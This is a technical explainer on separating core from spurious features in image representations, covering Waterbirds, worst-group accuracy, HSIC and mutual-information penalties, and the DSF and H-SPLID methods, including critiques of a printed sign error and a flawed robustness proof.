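# Separating core from spurious features with linear autoencoders and independence penalties

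## Spurious features, group labels and measures of dependence

A spurious feature is information in an input that predicts the label in the training data only because the two happen to occur together there. Cows mostly appear in photographs with grass behind them and camels with sand, so a classifier trained on them can score well by using the ground, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. A core feature is information that determines the label and stays predictive when the setting changes, such as the shape of the animal. In *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020) describe a training set in which every cauliflower is white, so colour predicts the class very well but fails on a purple cauliflower. They treat a feature as core if its distribution, given the object, stays roughly the same in combinations of object and attribute that were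 missing from the training set.

The strength of a feature's association with the label does not show whether the feature is core or spurious, so someone has to supply that distinction separately. *FiLoRA* (2026), a paper on controlling which features a model relies on, measured how informative different features are about the label in two datasets. In MM-IMDb, where the task is to predict a film's genre, features of appearance and setting were more informative than several mostly core features. In RAVDESS, a controlled dataset of emotional expressions, core and spurious features were about equally informative.

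One family of methods gives every training image a second label that records the spurious attribute. These methods use both labels to split the vector of numbers that a network computes for an image into one part for the class label, one for the background and a residual for everything else.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it from two older image collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The birds come from CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with the species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and albatrosses) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and the rest as landbirds. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs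 of locations. The water scenes were oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were placed on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

Since the experimenters chose the backgrounds, nobody has to argue about whether the background is spurious, and its value for every image is on record. A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, and a group label says which combination an image has. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines it in the same way, as the pair of class label and "confounder label". Where the attribute is continuous, such as the size of an object, that study simply cuts it into two values, so a group label can be cruder than the thing it stands for. In Waterbirds two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and Roder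 and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give their sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

That makes 4,795 training images. Another 1,199 images are for validation, which researchers use to tune their settings, and 5,794 are for testing. In these two sets, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of the birds of each class on land and half on water. With a 95/5 split, the rare groups would have been too small for a reliable measurement. The balanced validation set is also a convenience that a real application would usually lack, as they point out. A validation set drawn from skewed data is skewed too, which makes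 tuning for the rare groups harder and noisier.

### Why average accuracy hides the failure

Consider a rule that ignores the bird altogether and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is also wrong on every single landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) exposes this. It is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst,

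$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g ,$$

and for the background rule it is zero.

Real networks fall between the rule and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way, by minimising the average loss over all training images. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had perfect accuracy on every group of training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the training accuracy did not reveal the problem. When they stopped training early, the gap was wider, with 93.8% test accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

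This is possible because of how they computed the average. The test set is balanced and the training set is not, so they weighted each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose 1.2 points. Roder and Schweighofer prefer to count all test images equally, which would lower the background rule's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Average accuracies on Waterbirds from different papers are therefore often not comparable. WGA does not depend on the weighting, which is one more reason to look at it first.

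The gap persists in newer models. Roder and Schweighofer's own ResNet-50, trained in the standard way, scored 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a large model that takes images and text, without training it on the dataset. Instructed to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group.

### A fixed representation and a linear classifier on it

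A network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a label in many steps. The input to the last step is a vector, called the representation and written $z$, which has 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50. Fixing the representation means leaving the network's weights as they are after pretraining on a large collection of images, running every Waterbirds image through the network once, and keeping the vectors. All further training happens on these vectors.

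The simplest thing to train on them is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in $z$ by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive:

$$\text{score}(z) = w^\top z + b .$$

A linear classifier separates the two classes with a flat boundary. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

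Such a classifier works from everything the network has encoded in $z$, including the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained linear classifiers on two fixed models that had learnt from paired images and captions. They got 79.8% average accuracy and 61.6% WGA with CLIP, and 83.6% and 67.4% with the newer SigLIP 2. The choice of network makes a large difference. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, used DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels, and got 88.7% and 72.7% with the smallest model and 97.8% and 92.8% with the largest. A large enough representation evidently makes the bird much easier to identify with a linear boundary, though WGA is five points below average accuracy even with the largest model.

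Some of this success may be specific to Waterbirds, where the birds tend to be near the centre of the image. Rammohan and colleagues also tested a method that learns where in the image to attend, and its WGA fell by 18.2 points on a subset of images with off-centre birds.

Zaazou and Thomas offer a partial reason to expect that a linear operation could separate bird from background. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds 300,000 times and compared the representation of each composite with the sum of the representations of the object and background alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.9 for SigLIP 2, but only about 0.65 for DINOv2 and a little over 0.7 for most networks trained on labelled images. If a scene's representation is close to a sum of two vectors, subtracting one of them is at least conceivable. The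 figures need some discounting because, as Zaazou and Thomas note, the vectors of natural images all lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have fairly similar vectors. A sum is also easy to undo only if birds and backgrounds occupy different directions, which the similarity does not measure.

### The linear autoencoder and its objective

An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an input to a code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to the input's shape. It is trained to make its output match its input. In a linear autoencoder, both maps are matrices. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) note in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* that a linear autoencoder with a code shorter than the input and a squared-error loss amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

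Here the input is the fixed representation $z$ itself, and the code consists of three blocks: the label block $z_y$, the background block $z_c$ and the residual block $z_n$. If $E$ is the encoder matrix and $D$ the decoder matrix, then

$$(z_y, z_c, z_n) = E z, \qquad \hat z = D\,(z_y, z_c, z_n).$$

When the three blocks together have as many numbers as $z$, any invertible $E$ allows a perfect reconstruction. Reconstruction alone then has no preference about what goes where, and the division of labour has to come from other terms. With $y$ for the label and $c$ for the background, the generic objective is

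$$L = \mathrm{CE}(W_y z_y,\, y) + \mathrm{CE}(W_c z_c,\, c) + \alpha\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{Dep}(z_y, z_c),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $W_y$ and $W_c$ are small linear classifiers trained along with the rest, Dep is some measure of statistical dependence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the experimenter sets. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, applied an objective of this form to Waterbirds.

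The label loss is low only if a linear classifier can predict the label from $z_y$, so minimizing it puts information about the bird into that block. The background loss does the same for the background and $z_c$. Neither loss keeps other information out of its block. A label block containing a complete copy of $z$, including information about the water in the background, would still satisfy the label loss.

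Requiring reconstruction forces the encoder to put whatever the first two blocks leave out into the residual $z_n$. Without this requirement, the encoder could keep one direction for the label and one for the background and discard the rest, and $z_n$ would serve no purpose.

Only the independence penalty acts against leakage, which occurs when information about an attribute can still be read from a block meant to exclude it. As written, the penalty compares $z_y$ with $z_c$ but does not include the residual $z_n$, so $z_n$ may still contain label and background information.

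Atzmon and colleagues used the same components with nonlinear networks, which they trained to recognise objects and their attributes in new combinations. Their loss is a weighted sum of a data term, an independence term and a term that keeps the labels recoverable from the learned vectors.

### Covariance, mutual information and HSIC

The effect of the penalty depends on what Dep measures. Two variables are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Equivalently, their joint distribution $p(a,b)$ equals the product of the marginals, $p(a)\,p(b)$, where a marginal is the distribution of one variable by itself.

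The oldest measure is covariance,

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a - \mathbb{E}a)(b - \mathbb{E}b)\big],$$

the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. Divided by both standard deviations it becomes the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Between label and background in the Waterbirds training set the correlation is 0.87. Covariance is cheap and easy to differentiate, but it registers only straight-line relations. Let $a$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $b = a^2$. The covariance is zero, although $a$ fixes $b$ completely.

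Mutual information (MI) has no such blind spot. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other,

$$I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For Waterbirds the group counts are enough to work it out. A randomly drawn training image carries 0.78 bits of uncertainty about its label, somewhat less than the one bit of a fair coin because landbirds are more common. Once the background is known, 0.24 bits are left. The MI is the difference, 0.54 bits.

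That sum was easy to compute because the label and background take two values each. The blocks $z_y$ and $z_c$, however, are vectors of real numbers, perhaps with hundreds of entries, and their joint distribution has no known formula. In practice, one has to bound the MI or estimate it from samples, often by training another neural network.

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC avoids the extra network, and Atzmon and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing it. It is designed to detect dependence that covariance misses. In the example above, $a$ and $b$ had zero covariance, but $a^2$ and $b$ do not. Two variables $a$ and $b$ are independent when $f(a)$ and $g(b)$ are uncorrelated for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$, including nonlinear ones. HSIC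 checks a whole family of such functions at once.

HSIC measures dependence using kernels. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity between two points and, as *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains, must be expressible as an inner product $\langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle$ of feature vectors. The linear kernel $x^\top x'$ uses the points themselves as features. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ corresponds to infinitely many features, but computing HSIC requires only the similarities, not the features themselves. HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between the features of one variable and the features of the other. With a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero if and only if the variables are independent.

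*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) uses an equivalent definition of HSIC, as a distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. The original pairs $(z_y, z_c)$ from the images are a sample from the joint distribution. Shuffling the $z_c$ values among the images gives each $z_y$ a random partner, which produces a sample from the product of the marginals. HSIC is the squared distance between the average features of the pairs in the two samples, in the limit of many images. If shuffling does not change the distribution of the pairs, the blocks are independent.

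For $n$ images Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024), in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, give the estimate

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_n(z_y, z_c) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

$K$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of similarities whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the kernel between the label blocks of images $i$ and $j$. $L$ is the same matrix for the background block. The centering matrix is $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides removes the mean of the features, just as covariance uses deviations from the mean. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Here it equals the centered similarity in $K$ times the centered similarity in $L$, summed over all pairs of images. The estimate is large when images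 that resemble each other in the label block also resemble each other in the background block. Some works divide by $n^2$ instead of $(n-1)^2$, which makes little difference for large samples.

### A worked example with four images

Take one image from each group and let each block be a single number. The label block is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background block is 1 for water and −1 for land. In the order waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land, this gives $z_y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $z_c = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. With linear kernels the tables are

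$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both lists already have mean zero, so centring changes nothing. Multiplying the tables entry by entry gives eight products of 1 and eight of −1, which add up to 0. HSIC is therefore 0, as it should be, because bird and background are independent in this small dataset.

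If the background block is a copy of the label block, $z_c = z_y$, then all sixteen products are 1. They sum to 16, so HSIC is $16/(4-1)^2 = 16/9 \approx 1.78$. When each block is a single number and the kernels are linear, HSIC is the square of the sample covariance, here $(4/3)^2$.

Leakage is an intermediate case. Adding half of the original background block to the label block makes the label block $(1.5, 0.5, -0.5, -1.5)$. The signs are still right for all four birds, so a classifier that uses the sign makes no mistakes, but HSIC between the label block and the original background block rises from 0 to 4/9.

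As Su and colleagues warn, HSIC with linear kernels can be zero even when the blocks are dependent, a weakness it shares with covariance. It can also be lowered without reducing dependence. Shrinking both blocks to a tenth of their size divides it by 10,000, but the blocks remain as dependent as before and their MI does not change. The classifiers and the decoder can compensate with weights ten times as large, which leaves the other three terms of the objective unchanged. A Gaussian kernel of fixed width $\sigma$ has the same problem, since it barely distinguishes between points that are close enough together. Su and colleagues prevent this shrinking by requiring the encoder's directions to have length one.

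A more basic difficulty is that label and background are dependent in the data, with 0.54 bits of mutual information in the Waterbirds training set. If $z_y$ gives the label without error and $z_c$ the background, the two blocks must share at least as much information, so even a perfect separation would incur the penalty on this training set. Reducing the penalty to zero would require making one of the blocks less accurate at its own task. Group balancing, which resamples the training data until every group is equally frequent, removes the conflict because it makes label and background independent. To match the 3,498 landbirds on land, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has to appear about 62 times.

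If the training set has no minority-group images, there are none to repeat. Label and background then coincide on every training image, so the label loss and the background loss define the same task, and no term in the objective determines which block should hold the bird. When Roder and Schweighofer ran ordinary training on only the two majority groups, the WGA of their ResNet-50 fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

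## Splitting a representation without background labels: DSF and H-SPLID

Background labels must be recorded for every training image, and they often do not exist outside constructed datasets such as Waterbirds. DSF (2019) and H-SPLID (2025) learn from class labels alone and divide a representation into a label block $z_y$ and a residual block $z_n$. Neither has a background block, because nothing in the training data would define one, so the background is supposed to end up in the residual. Both also train a nonlinear network, whereas the linear autoencoder works on a fixed representation.

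### The objective of DSF

Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, designed DSF to make a classifier ignore nuisances. A nuisance is a factor that does not bear on the label, such as the angle of a handwritten digit or the lighting of a face. Writing $x$ for the input image, they maximise

$$J = \alpha\, I(z_y; y) + I(x; \{z_y, z_n\}) - \lambda\, I(z_y; x) - \gamma\, I(z_y; z_n).$$

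The $\alpha$ term is the information the label block carries about the label. The next term is the information the two blocks together carry about the image, and it keeps the encoder from discarding information. The $\lambda$ term limits how much information about the image the label block can hold (usually called compression), and the $\gamma$ term penalises dependence between the blocks. In training, a classification loss on $z_y$ and a reconstruction loss on both blocks replace the two positive terms. The generic objective for the linear autoencoder has a counterpart to every term except compression.

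A toy case shows why DSF has both penalties. Suppose an image consists of two independent fair coin flips: which of two digits it shows, and whether the digit tilts left or right. The label is the digit. Counting information in bits gives:

| $z_y$ contains | $z_n$ contains | $I(z_y;x)$ | $I(z_n;x)$ | $I(z_y;z_n)$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit | tilt | 1 | 1 | 0 | $\alpha+2-\lambda$ |
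| digit and tilt | tilt | 2 | 1 | 1 | $\alpha+2-2\lambda-\gamma$ |
| digit and tilt | nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | $\alpha+2-2\lambda$ |
| digit | digit and tilt | 1 | 2 | 1 | $\alpha+2-\lambda-\gamma$ |

Putting the digit in the label block and the tilt in the residual gives the highest $J$ whenever $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both positive. If $\lambda$ were zero, $J$ would be just as high with everything in the label block and an empty residual, because an empty block is independent of any other. An independence penalty between the blocks therefore does not alone keep nuisances out of the label block. If $\gamma$ were zero, $J$ would be just as high with a second copy of the digit in the residual.

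### Rewriting the dependence between the blocks

The hard term to compute is $I(z_y; z_n)$. Jaiswal and colleagues replace it with three quantities that each involve the image. Their derivation uses the chain rule of mutual information, by which the information that $z_y$ carries about the pair $(x, z_n)$ can be added up in either order:

$$I(z_y; x) + I(z_y; z_n \mid x) = I(z_y; z_n) + I(z_y; x \mid z_n).$$

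A term such as $I(z_y; z_n \mid x)$ is the mutual information that remains between $z_y$ and $z_n$ once $x$ is known. Here it is zero. The encoder computes both blocks from the image and nothing else, so for a given image the residual gives no further information about the label block. (If the encoder adds random noise, it must draw the noise for the two blocks separately.) This leaves

$$I(z_y; z_n) = I(z_y; x) - I(z_y; x \mid z_n).$$

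The chain rule also splits the information that both blocks carry about the image into what $z_n$ provides and what $z_y$ adds to it, $I(x; \{z_y, z_n\}) = I(z_n; x) + I(z_y; x \mid z_n)$. Solving this for the last term and substituting gives

$$I(z_y; z_n) = I(z_y; x) + I(z_n; x) - I(x; \{z_y, z_n\}).$$

The dependence between the blocks is thus the amount of information about the image that both contain. In the toy case where both blocks contain the tilt, this is $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$ bit.

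Putting this identity into $J$ and collecting terms removes the dependence term altogether:

$$J = \alpha\, I(z_y; y) + (1+\gamma)\, I(x; \{z_y, z_n\}) - (\lambda+\gamma)\, I(z_y; x) - \gamma\, I(z_n; x).$$

DSF-C (the C is for compression) makes the blocks independent by limiting the size of each while requiring that the two together still reproduce the image. Duplicated information uses capacity in both blocks without improving the reconstruction. The label block has the larger penalty, so information that does not help with the label incurs a smaller penalty in the residual.

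### Echo noise

DSF-C still needs $I(z_y; x)$ and $I(z_n; x)$. If a block were a continuous-valued deterministic function of the image, this information would generally be infinite, so the encoder has to add noise. The usual choice is Gaussian noise, as in a variational autoencoder, but this gives only an upper bound on the information. The bound is looser when the actual distribution of codes is further from an assumed one.

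Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*, found a kind of noise for which the information has an exact formula. The code is

$$z = f(x) + S(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ and $S$ are neural networks and $S(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that scales the noise. They build the noise $\varepsilon$ from other images $x^0, x^1, x^2, \dots$ drawn from the same data:

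$$\varepsilon = f(x^0) + S(x^0) f(x^1) + S(x^0) S(x^1) f(x^2) + \cdots$$

Each further image contributes a fainter echo. The code $z$ has the same form as this sum, except that the image being encoded comes first and the others move back one place. All the images come from the same distribution, so $z$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution, and therefore the same entropy $H$ (the uncertainty in a variable). For a known image, $z$ is just $\varepsilon$ shifted by $f(x)$ and scaled by $S(x)$. Shifting leaves entropy unchanged and scaling adds $\log|\det S(x)|$, so

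$$I(z; x) = H(z) - H(z \mid x) = H(\varepsilon) - H(\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}\log|\det S(x)| = -\mathbb{E}\log|\det S(x)|.$$

In the smallest case, $f(x)$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $S(x) = \tfrac12$. Then $\varepsilon = f(x^0) + \tfrac12 f(x^1) + \tfrac14 f(x^2) + \cdots$ has random binary digits, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The code $f(x) + \tfrac12\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1 if $f(x) = 0$ and between 1 and 2 if $f(x) = 1$. It is also spread evenly between 0 and 2, and it determines $f(x)$ completely, so it carries one bit of information about $f(x)$, which agrees with $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$.

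The infinite sum converges if $f$ is bounded and every scale in $S$ is below 1. A block with no information would need a scale of 1 and infinite noise, so Brekelmans and colleagues cap the scale slightly below 1, and every block retains a little information. In DSF, the sum also stops after as many terms as there are images in a training batch.

The formula gives the exact information each block carries about the image, but DSF-C only bounds the dependence between the blocks. The reconstruction loss gives a lower bound on the joint term $I(x; \{z_y, z_n\})$. Since the identity subtracts that term, DSF-C minimises an upper bound on the dependence, which is tight only if the decoder reconstructs well.

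### The HSIC version and a sign error in print

The other version, DSF-H, keeps the compression of the label block and replaces $I(z_y; z_n)$ with the HSIC between the two blocks. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) had already used HSIC this way. Tschannen and colleagues note in their review that most related methods of the time penalised dependence among all the individual numbers in the code. Penalising only the dependence between blocks lets the numbers within a block depend on one another, as a split into blocks requires.

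Jaiswal and colleagues cite Lopez and colleagues for their estimator, but the two printed formulas differ in a sign. Let $k_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in the label block and $l_{ij}$ their similarity in the residual. The formula in Lopez and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}\, l_{ij} + \frac{1}{n^4}\sum_{i,j,q,r} k_{ij}\, l_{qr} - \frac{2}{n^3}\sum_{i,j,q} k_{ij}\, l_{iq},$$

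which is the trace formula $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)/n^2$ written out. The DSF paper has a plus sign before the last sum. A label block that is the same for every image shows that the minus sign is right. Such a block is independent of everything, and all its similarities under a Gaussian kernel are 1. If $\bar l$ is the average similarity in the residual, the correct formula gives $\bar l + \bar l - 2\bar l = 0$, while the version with the plus sign gives $4\bar l$. Gaussian similarities are always positive, so the misprinted quantity can never reach zero. It also falls as the images move apart within each block, whether or not the blocks are dependent. The plus sign is probably a slip in the text and not in the code, but anyone implementing DSF-H from the paper should change it.

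Jaiswal and colleagues describe DSF-C and DSF-H as equivalent. Both aim to make the blocks independent, but when the blocks are still dependent, they can rank two encoders differently. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that mutual information is not a monotonic function of HSIC. The proof uses the fact that rescaling a variable changes HSIC but not mutual information.

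### The results on rotated digits

In their main 2019 test, Jaiswal and colleagues trained on MNIST handwritten digits rotated by 0, ±22.5 or ±45 degrees. They then measured how well a classifier on $z_y$ recognised digits at these angles and at angles not used in training. To measure leakage, they trained a separate two-layer network to predict the angle from $z_y$. Guessing among the five angles gives an accuracy of 0.200.

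The previous best method was UAI, which Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*. UAI also splits the representation without nuisance labels. It adds random noise to the label block before reconstruction, so the decoder has to rely mostly on the residual. DSF-E is a reduced version of DSF that only compresses the label block, without an independence penalty.

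| Method | Digit, trained angles | Digit, ±55° | Digit, ±65° | Angle predicted from $z_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAI | 0.977 | 0.856 | 0.696 | 0.338 |
| DSF-E | 0.980 | 0.865 | 0.707 | 0.200 |
| DSF-C | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.724 | 0.200 |
| DSF-H | 0.981 | 0.873 | 0.732 | 0.200 |

DSF-H was the most accurate at the unseen angles, and the two-layer network could recover nothing about the angle from DSF-H's label block. The drop in leakage did not require the independence penalty, because DSF-E reached 0.200 without one. Compression was enough, as the toy case would suggest, so the leakage results would look the same whether or not the HSIC term worked as intended. The penalty added a smaller gain in accuracy at the unseen angles, from 0.865 to 0.873 at ±55 degrees.

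The pattern was similar on photographs of 264 people taken in five poses and four kinds of lighting. DSF-H identified the person with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for UAI. A network trained on UAI's label block predicted the lighting with an accuracy of 0.61, while one trained on DSF's label block only reached the chance level of 0.25. DSF-E again matched the full method on leakage.

Three older methods that used the angle labels left more of the angle readable than UAI did, with accuracies between 0.38 and 0.39. This result reflects on those methods but doesn't show that labels are unhelpful, because the task did not require them. Jaiswal and colleagues did not tie particular angles to particular digits the way Waterbirds ties water to waterbirds. The angle was therefore useless for predicting the digit, and a method could remove it by discarding whatever did not help with prediction.

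### The mask and the losses of H-SPLID

H-SPLID (Miklautz, Shi et al., 2025) splits the representation by sorting its dimensions into two blocks. An encoder network produces a vector $z$ of $m$ numbers, and a mask $\beta$ gives each number a weight between 0 and 1. The label block is $z_y = \beta \odot z$ and the residual is $z_n = (1-\beta) \odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The classifier receives only $z_y$. After training, Miklautz and colleagues round the mask at 0.5 so that each dimension belongs to one block.

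Besides cross-entropy, the loss has two clustering terms,

$$\mathcal L_s = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert \beta \odot (z_i - \mu_k)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal L_n = \sum_i \lVert (1-\beta) \odot (z_i - \mu)\rVert^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the set of images in class $k$, $\mu_k$ is their mean and $\mu$ is the mean of all images. $\mathcal L_s$ draws the images of a class together in the label block. $\mathcal L_n$ draws all images together in the residual, regardless of class.

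Training alternates between the network and the mask. With the mask fixed, the network trains for one pass through the data. With the network fixed, the best mask has a closed form. Let $W_j$ be the total squared distance of the images from their own class means in dimension $j$, and $T_j$ their total squared distance from the overall mean. If $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_n$ are the weights of the two clustering terms, the part of the loss that involves $\beta_j$ is $\lambda_s \beta_j^2 W_j + \lambda_n (1-\beta_j)^2 T_j$, and its minimum is at

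$$\beta_j = \frac{\lambda_n T_j}{\lambda_s W_j + \lambda_n T_j}.$$

When each class clusters tightly around its own value, $W_j$ is small, $\beta_j$ is close to 1, and the dimension goes to the label block. When a dimension does not distinguish the classes, $W_j$ is almost as large as $T_j$ and $\beta_j$ is lower. The new mask is a weighted average of this value and the old mask, which steadies training.

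The published formula does not fit the published results. Images are never further from their class means in total than from the overall mean, so $W_j \le T_j$ and $\beta_j$ cannot fall below $\lambda_n/(\lambda_s+\lambda_n)$. With the weights Miklautz and colleagues chose for their main experiment, $\lambda_s = 0.1$ and $\lambda_n = 0.2$, that minimum is two thirds. Every dimension would therefore be above the threshold of 0.5, yet they report a label block of 14 dimensions out of 512. Their settings include a parameter called "shared space variation" that is not in the formula and may explain the difference.

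### Two HSIC penalties instead of one

The remaining two terms of the loss are $\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x, z_y)$ and $\rho_n\,\mathrm{HSIC}(y, z_n)$. They penalise dependence between the image and the label block, and between the label and the residual, whereas DSF-H penalises dependence between the two blocks. Penalising $\mathrm{HSIC}(x, z_y)$ serves the same purpose as compression in DSF. Cross-entropy keeps the information the classifier needs in the label block, and the penalty removes the rest. Penalising $\mathrm{HSIC}(y, z_n)$ keeps label information out of the residual, which prevents the encoder from spreading it over both blocks.

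This choice penalises the solution in the toy case, where the label block held everything and the residual was empty. HSIC between the blocks is zero there, but HSIC between the label block and the image is large. The penalty always conflicts with cross-entropy, because a label block that was independent of the image could not classify it. Miklautz and colleagues normalise HSIC to make it insensitive to scale, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the block. *FairSplit* (2026), a method that splits representations for fair classification, uses the same normalisation.

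Unlike DSF, H-SPLID has no reconstruction loss, and both terms that involve its residual $z_n$ are lowest when $z_n$ is the same for every image. Miklautz and colleagues describe the residual as capturing the background and other variation, but nothing in the loss requires it to do so. The method is therefore better understood as a way to clean the label block than to record the background.

### What the robustness theorem bounds

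Miklautz and colleagues also offer a theorem about how far the classifier's output can move when someone alters the image slightly. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of class scores and $\delta(x)$ any alteration of length at most $r$. The theorem bounds the average change:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x+\delta(x)) - h(x)\rVert \;\le\; r\,C\sqrt{ks}\;\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x, z_y) + o(r).$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $s$ is the number of dimensions in the label block, and $o(r)$ is an error that becomes negligible for small alterations. The constant $C$ depends on the other assumptions. The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and cut off at a fixed radius. It also assumes that the encoder is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input, and that the final layer's weights are bounded. The kernels must be universal,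 meaning that their associated functions can approximate any continuous function, and a single constant must bound all of these functions. According to the theorem, a classifier is stable when its label block is small and depends little on the image.

The published proof does not establish this. For Gaussian inputs, the average slope of $h$ along an input coordinate is proportional to the covariance between that coordinate and $h$, apart from a small error due to the cut-off. HSIC bounds this covariance and therefore the average slope. But the change in the output depends on the average absolute slope, which the proof wrongly treats as no larger than the absolute value of the average slope. It is always at least as large, and can be strictly larger. For $h(x) = x^2$ and inputs spread symmetrically around zero, the average slope is zero, although the slope is nonzero at every input except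 zero. The assumptions about the kernels also conflict, because a function space of this kind contains every multiple of its members, so no single constant can bound them all.

Even a repaired theorem would have little to do with spurious features. It would cover small changes anywhere in an image and inputs far simpler than photographs. It would also apply to a label block that encoded the water and ignored the bird. The support for H-SPLID therefore comes from its experiments.

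### Attacks on the irrelevant part of the image

The simplest experiment places two MNIST digits side by side and labels the image with the left one. The right digit is chosen at random, so a good classifier should ignore it. Miklautz and colleagues attacked only the right digit, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. A network trained with cross-entropy alone had an accuracy of 96.86% on clean images and 31.76% under attack. With H-SPLID, the figures were 97.14% and 87.46%. A classifier using only the residual got 8.57%, about chance for ten digits, so H-SPLID had kept the label information out of the residual.

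The test on photographs used images of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras from COCO, a dataset that includes object outlines. The attack changed only pixels outside the animal, each by at most 3/255 of its range. The comparison methods included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and several penalties that favour sparse networks.

| Method | Clean images | Background attack (PGD) | Background attack (AutoAttack) |
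|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.1% | 34.4% | 26.4% |
| Weight decay | 94.3% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 57.5% | 52.6% |

H-SPLID keeps its advantage under AutoAttack, a combination of several stronger attacks. No other method tested exceeded 43.0% under PGD or 38.8% under AutoAttack. When Miklautz and colleagues removed parts of the loss and tuned each variant separately, the clustering terms alone gave 43.7% under PGD, the HSIC terms alone gave 42.7%, and both together gave 57.1%.

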